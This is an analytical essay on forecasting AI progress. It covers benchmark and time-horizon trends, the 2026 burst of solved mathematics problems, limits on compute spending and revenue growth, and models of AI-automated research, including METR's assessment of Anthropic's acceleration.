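Whether extrapolation works may depend on whether AI can already do the task at all. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an Epoch AI essay, that past trends are often the best guide to tasks that AI already does with minimal competence. He thinks trends are a poor guide to tasks that AI can't do or does very badly, and he expects most of AI's future economic value to come from those tasks.

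Part of the problem is that a benchmark score may not rise steadily even when ability does. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 1 to 2 percent in a year. If it kept rising by one percentage point a year, it would take another 48 years to reach 50 percent. If ability rose steadily under the formula behind the ECI, the score would get there in five and a half years. If the score is still zero, there is no trend to extend.

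Erdil gives historical examples of people who expected future AI to be a better version of the AI of their time. When Frey and Osborne estimated in 2013 which jobs computers could take over, they thought computers would need programmers to write rules for every contingency, and deep learning soon proved them wrong. After deep learning succeeded, some economists described AI as a technology for making cheap predictions, just before systems that write text and draw pictures became prominent. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do didn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions.

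Erdil makes the same criticism of Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7 percent over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models could affect about 20 percent of tasks, and automation would be worth paying for in 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. A productivity gain of about 17.6 percent on those tasks gives an overall gain of 0.8 percent. Erdil finds this reasonable if AI stays much like the language models of 2024. But if AI came to affect 60 percent of tasks, and automation were worth paying for in 80 percent of those, the same calculation would give a gain of more than 8 percent.

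Erdil instead starts from how much computation human learning takes. A brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a 30-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so 10^24 operations should be enough to learn what a person learns. The largest training runs passed that level around 2023, so he concludes that developers mainly lack a good enough learning algorithm. Evolution used at most 10^45 operations to find one, while people had so far used perhaps 10^26 to 10^30 in their search.

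Erdil then assumes that the compute needed to find such an algorithm is equally likely to fall in any of the remaining orders of magnitude. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover 3 of those 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, which gives a chance of 16 to 20 percent. He halves this to 10 percent in case the model is wrong, then argues that the real chance is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

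That figure depends heavily on the even spread, which is a guess. The method also extrapolates a thousandfold growth in compute. Erdil's examples are all of people who expected too little of AI, but people have also been too optimistic about tasks AI couldn't yet do, as with the prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. His argument is more convincing about which tasks AI will master first. He expects AI to match people sooner at scientific reasoning than at perception and movement, because evolution gave people much better algorithms for the latter. He made this prediction in March 2025, about a year and a half before AI's largest successes in mathematics.

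### Benchmarks ahead of practice

A trend can also make AI look more capable than it is at real work. The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons based on benchmarks with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. For each company, he converted a model's ECI score into an equivalent METR horizon at 80 percent success. For OpenAI, this horizon was 33 times as long as the real tasks on which the company's own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer) succeed 80 percent of the time. For Google, it was 41 times as long. The horizons projected in the *AI 2027* scenario were 111 times as long as the real tasks for OpenAI and 114 times as long for Google.

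The ratios are larger still for the best model available from any company. Naam puts that model's converted horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026, which is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google. Those ratios imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 12 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about 9 minutes.

Twelve minutes looks very low beside the success rates that OpenAI published in November. They cover tasks that its researchers gave to agents and that the agents completed without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

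| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's success curve shows how such rates can be consistent with a 12-minute horizon. If the typical tasks in the two bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a curve through the October figures has a 50 percent horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes. For the March figures, the horizons are 51 minutes and 13 minutes, respectively. The odds of success in the two bands are closer together in October, so the curve is flatter and a task has to be much shorter to raise the success rate from 50 to 80 percent.

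This rough calculation uses only two points, and 80 percent is well outside the range they cover, but it suggests that the pace of progress depends a lot on the success rate chosen. The 50 percent horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while the 80 percent horizon grew by about 30 percent. Naam's finding that the 80 percent horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly than forecast is therefore compatible with rapid improvement on longer tasks.

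The gap remains even if we use the 50 percent horizon instead of the 80 percent one. According to Faisal, the models with a horizon of about a work week include OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra. A 40-hour work week is about 18 times as long as a 50 percent horizon of 2.2 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that difference is about 15 months of progress.

Naam's addendum responds to three objections, one of which is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. The index has risen by about 14 points a year, so at the recent doubling time each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about four points. A ratio of 33 is five doublings, so the conversion would have to be wrong by about 21 points to explain the whole ratio, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The larger ratios are more vulnerable to this objection. At METR's usual ratio between the two horizons, an 80 percent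 horizon of 26.7 hours would imply a 50 percent horizon of at least 100 hours, much longer than METR's later estimate of about a work week.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. This could affect the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best model from any company, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which match the models. Anthropic has not published comparable data, and METR reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in its assessment at Anthropic.

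The third objection is that some of the tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault on a machine the agent can't reach. If a fifth of tasks were like this, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80 percent of the time, and any real agent would have an 80 percent horizon close to zero. Leaving out that fifth would raise the October estimate from 16 minutes to about 44. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a factor of nearly three, but not a factor of 33.

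Differences in how the two measures count human time may matter more. Kwa and colleagues found that newcomers to a codebase can take 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates of human time assume a researcher who knows the company's systems, while METR's mostly reflect people new to the task, that difference in familiarity could account for much of a 33-fold ratio. The practical conclusion would still hold, because a company cares how long the job would take its own staff.

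OpenAI's success rates also have problems. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier judged whether earlier tasks had succeeded, and the results left out cases where it was uncertain. People had also stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures use an updated method and count only unaided success.

Agents' success rates also vary widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If a company had only these two kinds of task, raising the share of monitoring from 20 to 50 percent would raise overall success from 36 to 52 percent without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed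 what they delegate. Such changes could raise or lower the overall success rate, since researchers have also been giving agents longer and more demanding tasks.

The success rate that matters may also differ from 80 percent. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task and spends 20 minutes explaining it and checking the result. At a 46 percent success rate, this saves 63 minutes on average, and it saves time at any success rate above 11 percent. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep the agents. But checking work can take as long as doing it, and an unnoticed error can do harm that far outweighs the time saved.

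Naam is right that a benchmark horizon measured in days doesn't mean AI can reliably do a company's day-long tasks. His claim that AI is improving much more slowly than the charts suggest is less well supported, because it rests on a few months of data and a demanding success rate.

### A burst of solved problems

AI results in mathematics came sooner than most people expected. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results from an internal model that, by Retraction Watch's count, included solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz, the model had tried about 4,000, mostly from a single prompt. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even slightly beating the standard approximations is intractable for many optimisation problems. Three weeks later, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about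 how hard a basic logic problem is.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The corrections affect only a small part of the release, which also included computer-checkable versions of many proofs.

Benchmarks had given some warning. The best score on FrontierMath had risen from 2 to 94 percent in less than two years, so AI was clearly improving very quickly at hard mathematics. But FrontierMath's problems have known answers, so forecasters couldn't tell from the scores when AI would start to solve problems that nobody had solved. They had to guess how much harder those problems were, and the median AI researcher in the December 2024 survey had guessed that AI would take about three decades to solve them.

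A simple model shows how steady progress could produce such a burst. Suppose AI's ability on an index like the ECI rises by five points every six months, and AI solves each of 4,000 open problems as soon as its ability exceeds the problem's difficulty. The difficulties follow a bell curve with a mean of 190 and a standard deviation of 10. The benchmark's problems are easier, with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.15 in the ECI formula.

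| Month | Ability | Benchmark score | Open problems within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 155 | 68% | 1 |
| 6 | 160 | 82% | 5 |
| 12 | 165 | 90% | 25 |
| 18 | 170 | 95% | 91 |
| 24 | 175 | 98% | 267 |
| 30 | 180 | 99% | 635 |

In the last year, the benchmark gains only four points, so progress seems to be levelling off. Over the same year, the number of solvable problems rises sevenfold, even though ability never speeds up. This happens because the index is moving from the thin edge of the bell curve towards its middle, where many problems have similar difficulty. If the standard deviation were 5 instead of 10, the number of solvable problems would go from 1 to 635 in 15 months instead of 30.

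How companies test and release models can make the burst more sudden. If nobody tried the 4,000 problems until month 24 and all the solutions were then published together, 267 would appear on the same day, although models could have solved 91 of those problems six months earlier.

A forecaster who knew the distribution of difficulties could predict all of this, but a problem's difficulty is hard to estimate before someone solves it. Decades of failed human attempts are only weak evidence of how hard a problem is for a machine. Early successes by models are better evidence. In the example, anyone who saw the count go from 1 to 5 to 25 would have good reason to expect a burst, provided that the models were all tested on the same set of problems.

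The real burst may also have involved a jump in ability. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) discusses a METR analysis in which OpenAI's perplexity trend jumps around March 2026. gw suggests that OpenAI had struggled for two years to enlarge its pretraining runs, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw also guesses that the model behind the Navier–Stokes solution came from the same run of improvements. If so, the threshold model explains only part of what happened. But even someone who saw the jump in March could not have predicted from it which open problems would be solved by October.

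### From mathematics to AI research

Some people now treat mathematics as a preview of what will happen to AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

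The comparison between AI research and mathematics has some merit. People had thought both fields required original ideas, and forecasters who expected this to keep AI out of research mathematics were wrong. But a failed attempt can use far more resources in AI research than in mathematics. In October, OpenAI's model made progress on about 9 percent of the mathematics problems it tried. This was a strong result because failed attempts used few resources and a checker could identify many of the successes. A 9 percent success rate would be much less useful if every attempt required a large training run. OpenAI says compute may become a more important constraint as agents remove others.

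Many research decisions also have no quick test of success, which makes reinforcement learning harder to use for tasks like choosing a research direction, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. METR's November update included tasks of this sort. METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

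OpenAI's researchers also criticised their agents' judgement, according to The Rundown AI. They examined ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but said agents had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Even if agents learn to do every task a researcher can specify, research may not speed up in proportion. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release products only moderately faster than before. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because they do the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to specify.

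These are good reasons to doubt that AI research will follow mathematics on the same schedule, but weaker evidence that it won't follow at all. A model that designs no useful evaluations is at the bottom of the scale, where Erdil's argument applies and current performance is little help in predicting when improvement will come. Some parts of AI research are also almost as easy to check as a proof. An agent that finds a way to reach the same loss with less compute can show within a few hours that it works on a small model, though not that the gain will hold at a larger scale.

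## What happens to the trend if spending stops growing so fast?

Nearly all our evidence on the pace of AI progress comes from years when companies were rapidly increasing the resources they put into it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. If spending grew more slowly, progress would slow even if research remained as productive as before.

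The table gives Epoch AI's estimates as of November 2026. The last two rows come from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

| Input | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5× |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter | 2.5× |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× |

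The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also puts the growth of training compute at about fivefold a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts it at about fourfold. Recent figures are less certain because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

Staff numbers have grown more slowly than compute. Epoch AI's data imply that headcount grew about 1.7-fold a year at OpenAI and threefold at Anthropic, counting all employees, not only researchers. Nobody outside the laboratories has good data on how experiment compute has grown, but Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so its experiment compute probably grew quickly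 too.

Most of the growth in training compute came from higher spending. Each year, cost rose 3.5-fold and chips improved 1.49-fold, which multiply to 5.2, close to the measured fivefold growth. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth. If companies stopped increasing what they spend on each training run, compute would grow only about 1.5-fold a year.

### The case for scaling until 2030

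Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, argues that training compute will probably keep growing four- to fivefold a year until 2030. The largest models would then take about 10^29 operations to train, a thousand times as many as the leading models at the time of writing. Epoch AI assumes that growth will continue unless there is a clear reason for it to stop. Making the same assumption in 2020 would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy.

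A shortage of electric power is one thing that could stop growth. If the trend continues, the largest training runs would need about 10 gigawatts by 2030, and only the largest power plants produce that much. Epoch AI replies that developers already spread some training across several sites and can add power fairly quickly with solar panels and batteries or with their own gas generators.

Developers may also soon run out of public human-written text. Images, video and audio might increase the data supply tenfold, if training on them proves useful enough. Models can also generate their own training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek is thought to have started with tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers for its R1 reasoning model, which then produced trillions of tokens from them.

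The supply of chips is a tighter limit. Epoch AI expected the world's installed AI computing power to grow 2.3-fold a year. The largest training runs used just 2.5 percent of the total, so they could take a larger share. But if their compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a single run would need every AI chip in the world after about five and a half years. The trend can therefore last until about 2030, but not much longer unless chip production speeds up.

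Epoch AI considers investment the largest uncertainty. The computing cluster for a leading model would cost about $200 billion by 2030, and companies will pay for it only if they expect enough revenue in return.

### Running out of room to grow

Laboratories' total use of compute could run into the same limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will use about 80 percent of it within five years. If the world total grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, they will get there in about three. (There are signs that growth in sales has slowed further, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant.)

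Once the laboratories use most of the world's AI compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. For it to keep quadrupling every year, the industry would have to increase its investment about 2.7-fold a year, even if chips kept improving at their recent rate. Epoch AI expects investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. If investment were $1 trillion in 2027 and then grew 2.7-fold a year, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that the growth of compute is "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon".

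This conflicts less with *AI in 2030* than it seems to. Both analyses allow several more years of fast growth, and the compute used in the largest training runs can grow faster than a laboratory's total compute if each run takes a larger share. But they give forecasters good reason not to extend the compute trend far beyond 2030, and some reason to expect it to slow a year or two before then.

Another source of growth, longer training runs, may end even sooner. Epoch AI finds that runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year, which accounts for roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a model that starts training later can use better chips and methods. If the trend continues, runs will reach that length around 2027. Training compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless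 developers made up the difference with more chips.

AI spending is already putting some strain on company finances. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, were expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that by the third quarter, five of these companies were on track to be investing more than their operations brought in. Further growth in spending would then depend on savings, borrowing or new shareholders.

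So far lenders have been willing to finance AI computing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for computing systems and data centres that Anthropic will use, under a plan the company announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion of this to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $30 billion of that debt. Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on most of the guaranteed part but wanted 8.5 percent on the unguaranteed part, which is repaid last.

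Epoch AI infers that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for tens of billions of dollars, and perhaps for hundreds. But Broadcom's guarantees on these loans also concentrate the risk, since it would have to cover losses just when demand for its chips was falling. Lenders' willingness to finance one fast-growing company in 2026 is weak evidence that they would finance an industry twenty times larger in 2030.

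Some earlier warnings of a slowdown came too soon. CSET saw initial signs that the growth of training compute was slowing and that diminishing returns were weakening the push to build larger models. Leicht (2024) warned in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* that funders might pull back if very profitable uses did not appear soon. He also argued that a plateau could end in a burst of progress, because chips would keep getting cheaper during it. At the recent rate of improvement, a company that returned to its old budget after five years would get about seven times as much compute.

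### The cheap gains from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gave recent progress a boost that laboratories can't repeat at the same price. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) that developers had increased the compute used for it about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. They could do this because they had started from almost nothing.

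Suppose that pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1. Increasing reinforcement learning to 10 units raises the total from 101 to 110, or 9 percent. Another tenfold increase raises it to 200, or 82 percent more. The next raises it to 1,100, which is 5.5 times as much, and after that each tenfold increase multiplies the total by nearly ten. A chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 already used equal amounts of compute for the two kinds of training.

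Ord also finds that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on compute. In OpenAI's results for o1 on a mathematics contest, using 100 times as much compute to answer the questions raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times as much compute. Ord estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much. For a model like Grok 4, that would mean replacing every chip in its data centre with five data centres of the same size.

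Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that these slopes come from very few data points and that methods have probably improved since o1. In one study at much smaller scale, a better algorithm more than doubled the slope. Ord also worries that models now need long, expensive reasoning to do well, but Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year.

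Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before scaling became expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic had said in early 2025 that they could keep up their rate of increase for only a year or two. Yet a year after Ord wrote, METR's time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. One reason may be that OpenAI had repaired its pretraining, which gave it another input to increase. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, OpenAI had built its leading models on the same pretrained model for 18 months.

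Ord's arithmetic about cost still holds. Part of the fast trend since 2024 came from an input that grew far faster than any budget can. Extending the trend assumes that something else will keep replacing that input's contribution.

### How much would progress slow?

Effective compute gives a rough estimate of the effect of slower spending. If training compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. (*From AGI to ASI* gives a conservative estimate of tenfold.) If companies then hold their spending constant, cheaper chips alone will raise training compute about 1.5-fold a year. If software efficiency keeps growing threefold, effective compute will grow about 4.5-fold a year.

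Ability tends to rise by a similar amount each time effective compute is multiplied by a given factor, so we should compare the logarithms of these growth rates. The new pace is ln 4.5 / ln 12, or about 61 percent of the old one. The table adds two cases in which software progress also slows.

| Case | Compute | Software | Effective compute | Pace | Time for four years of progress at the old pace |
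|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 4× | 3× | 12× | 100% | 4 years |
| Only compute slows | 1.5× | 3× | 4.5× | 61% | 6.6 years |
| Software slows too | 1.5× | 1.7× | 2.55× | 38% | 10.6 years |
| Software slows in proportion to compute | 1.5× | 1.38× | 2.07× | 29% | 13.7 years |

Software progress could slow because the yearly gain from scale-dependent innovations would shrink as soon as growth in training compute slowed. Researchers also need compute for experiments, but slower growth in experimental compute would affect progress more gradually.

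The research-output equation, in which software efficiency A grows at the rate R^λ × A^(−β), shows why. Suppose that λ and β are both 0.5, so r is 1, and that research effort R and efficiency have both been tripling every year. Then effort slows to growing 1.5-fold a year. On the first day of the slowdown, the laboratory has as many researchers and chips as the day before, and its problems are no harder, so efficiency is still growing at a rate of threefold a year.

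After that, efficiency growth slows. If g is the growth rate of efficiency and n is the growth rate of effort, both in natural logarithms, g changes at a proportional rate of λn − βg. At first this is 0.20 − 0.55, so g falls by about 35 percent a year. The fall slows as g approaches n. Annual efficiency growth drops to 2.3-fold after one year, twofold after two and 1.7-fold after five, and eventually settles at 1.5-fold.

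The 61 and 38 percent in the table can therefore apply to the same slowdown, 61 percent just after it begins and 38 percent about five years later. A forecaster who saw software progress hold up well in the first year might conclude that it didn't depend on spending, and would then be too optimistic about the next four years.

Growth in compute wouldn't slow all at once either. If the world's stock of AI chips had just tripled in a year and spending on new chips then remained constant, the stock would still double the next year and grow 1.7-fold the year after, as long as the old chips stayed in use.

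Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply similar reasoning to METR's time horizons. They assume that experiment compute is the only input that limits software progress, and they ignore the adjustment period because it lasts only months when compute is growing very fast. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, as in the last row of the table.

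If spending follows OpenAI's own projections, in which growth slows around 2028, AI is forecast to reach a one-month time horizon at 50 percent success in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80 percent success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

To check their theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. If the theory is right, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, at the same slope in both families. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation, although the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this evidence decisive.

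The proportional rule has less support now than it did then. The doubling time has since fallen from seven months to 3.6 months. Under the rule, the logarithm of compute would have had to grow nearly twice as fast, and nothing in the spending figures suggests that it did. The model is therefore better evidence that a slowdown in compute growth could cause long delays than evidence of how long those delays would be.

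### Extrapolating revenue

Spending can keep growing only if investors expect revenue to follow, and some forecasters extrapolate revenue directly. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) includes a simple example. In December 2025, it put the revenue of leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of current world output, around the end of 2031, because a 5,000-fold increase takes about 6.0 years (ln 5,000 / ln 4.1).

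The group gives this calculation some weight because AI could in principle do any kind of work. But it notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, that revenue trends often change, and that nobody knows how much revenue would show that AI had matched people. It prefers to extrapolate AI's abilities, using a model in which the growth of compute and labour can slow.

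Over the first few months, revenue grew faster than the trend. Extrapolating the trend gives about $45 billion for July 2026, but by Todd's count OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion. Epoch AI had warned that extrapolating such growth was aggressive, because both companies expected their growth to slow in 2026 and Anthropic's might already have begun to. Instead, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May.

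Over longer periods, small changes in the growth rate matter much more than the starting level. Restarting the calculation from $100 billion in July 2026 moves the date forward by only about half a year. But if growth started at 4.1-fold a year and its logarithm shrank by a fifth each year, growth would be 3.1-fold in the second year and 2.5-fold in the third. Starting from $20 billion, revenue would reach about $250 billion after two years, compared with $340 billion on the original trend. It would eventually level off at about $23 trillion, short of $100 trillion.

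Critics of this method object that a chart of past growth can't show whether the growth will continue without an account of what causes it. A restaurant chain with $4 billion in sales, growing 15 percent a year, would reach $100 trillion in about 72 years, and nobody expects it to. The AI calculation also comes close to assuming its conclusion, because AI companies could earn $100 trillion only if AI became capable of doing most of the economy's work.

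This objection is convincing for the later years but less so for the next one or two. A plausible explanation for recent growth is that customers pay for AI because it saves labour, the revenue pays for more compute, and the compute produces better AI. If so, growth might falter when laboratories run short of chips, which may happen around the end of 2029. The original trend still puts revenue below $6 trillion at that point. To stay on the trend, revenue would have to rise almost 18-fold in the following two years while compute grew more slowly, unless AI's own labour made up the difference.

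## What happens to the trend when AI does the research?

Until recently, people did nearly all AI research, so research effort grew only as fast as laboratories hired staff and bought chips. Once AI systems do part of the work, each improvement in AI adds to the effort behind the next one. Progress could then accelerate without limit, settle at a faster pace or fade, depending mainly on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

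### When progress feeds on itself

In the research-output equation, software efficiency A grows at the rate R^λ × A^(−β), where R is research effort. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Putting A in place of R, and leaving out a constant, gives:

growth rate of A = A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

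If λ is larger than β, so that the returns parameter r = λ/β exceeds 1, the growth rate rises as A rises. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and A grows exponentially without any new chips.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

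| λ | β | r | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 6 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 6 months | 21 months | 10 years |

In the top row, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the last, and the equation predicts infinitely many doublings in the year after the tenth doubling. Researchers call this kind of runaway progress a software intelligence explosion, because it needs no new hardware. No software can be infinitely efficient, so r would have to fall at some point. In the bottom row, progress never stops, but it looks less and less like an exponential.

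The calculation accounts only for the number of AI researchers. If each one also gets better at research, the feedback is stronger. The calculation also leaves out the months a laboratory needs to train a new model before using it, which would slow the feedback.

Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software by comparing gains in efficiency with the growth of a proxy for research effort. It got about 0.8 for the chess engine Stockfish, 1.4 for computer vision and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought started from the computer vision figure and adjusted it upward because measures of efficiency miss some of the ways better software makes models more capable. It also adjusted the figure downward, because some past progress came from growing experiment compute rather than from researchers, and because returns will probably diminish as software nears its limits. Its central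 estimate was about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

A central estimate just above 1 is weak support for an explosion when the range extends so far on both sides. All these estimates also come from years when people did the research, and r could change once machines do it.

### Experiments need chips

AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. A common way to include it is to write research effort as:

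R = L^a × E^(1 − a)

L is labour, E is experiment compute and a is the weight of labour, between 0 and 1. If AI supplies all the labour and the stock of chips is fixed, doubling A doubles L but leaves E unchanged. Effort then rises only by a factor of 2^a, and progress speeds up only if a × r exceeds 1. When labour and experiments matter equally, r has to exceed 2. (Forethought's adjustment for experiment compute already allows for some of this, so its 1.2 should still be compared with 1.)

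In practice, laboratories keep buying chips. Let compute grow at a constant rate n, and assume that before automation the human workforce grew at the same rate. Software efficiency then grew at r × n. After full automation, the AI workforce grows with both the number of chips and the efficiency of the software, so its growth rate is n + g, where g is the growth rate of A. In a steady state, the growth of effort has to offset the growing difficulty of ideas:

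λ × (a(n + g) + (1 − a)n) = β × g

Solving for g gives r × n / (1 − a × r), so software progress ends up 1/(1 − a × r) times as fast as before. If a × r is 0.25, automation makes it a third faster. At 0.5 the pace doubles, and at 0.75 it quadruples. The steady state disappears only when a × r reaches 1. AI could therefore double the pace of software progress permanently and still be far from an explosion. But the faster pace is a multiple of n, so it would still depend on laboratories buying more chips.

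The formula also assumes that extra labour always helps. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments to run, even infinitely fast researchers can only halve its length. They might shorten the wait by designing experiments that need less compute or by choosing better ones, but presumably only up to a point. One of the main disagreements about automated research is how much the wait for experiments would limit its speed. Evidence from inside a laboratory is more useful on this question than another decade of records on chess engines.

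### What METR found at Anthropic

Most of that evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team relied on records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

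Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public evidence is mainly AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

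Including unreleased models made a large difference. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, someone could still argue that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. The newer internal models lie too high to fit that pattern. Adding them also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed put the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean there was hardly any acceleration. Because the index has no natural unit, stretching or compressing its upper end changes how steep the most recent part of the trend looks.

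Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The choice matters for forecasts of the whole industry, because 1.4 would be a much smaller break in the trend than the one that came with reasoning models.

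METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. It thinks that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but staff described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

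### Evidence that outsiders can't check

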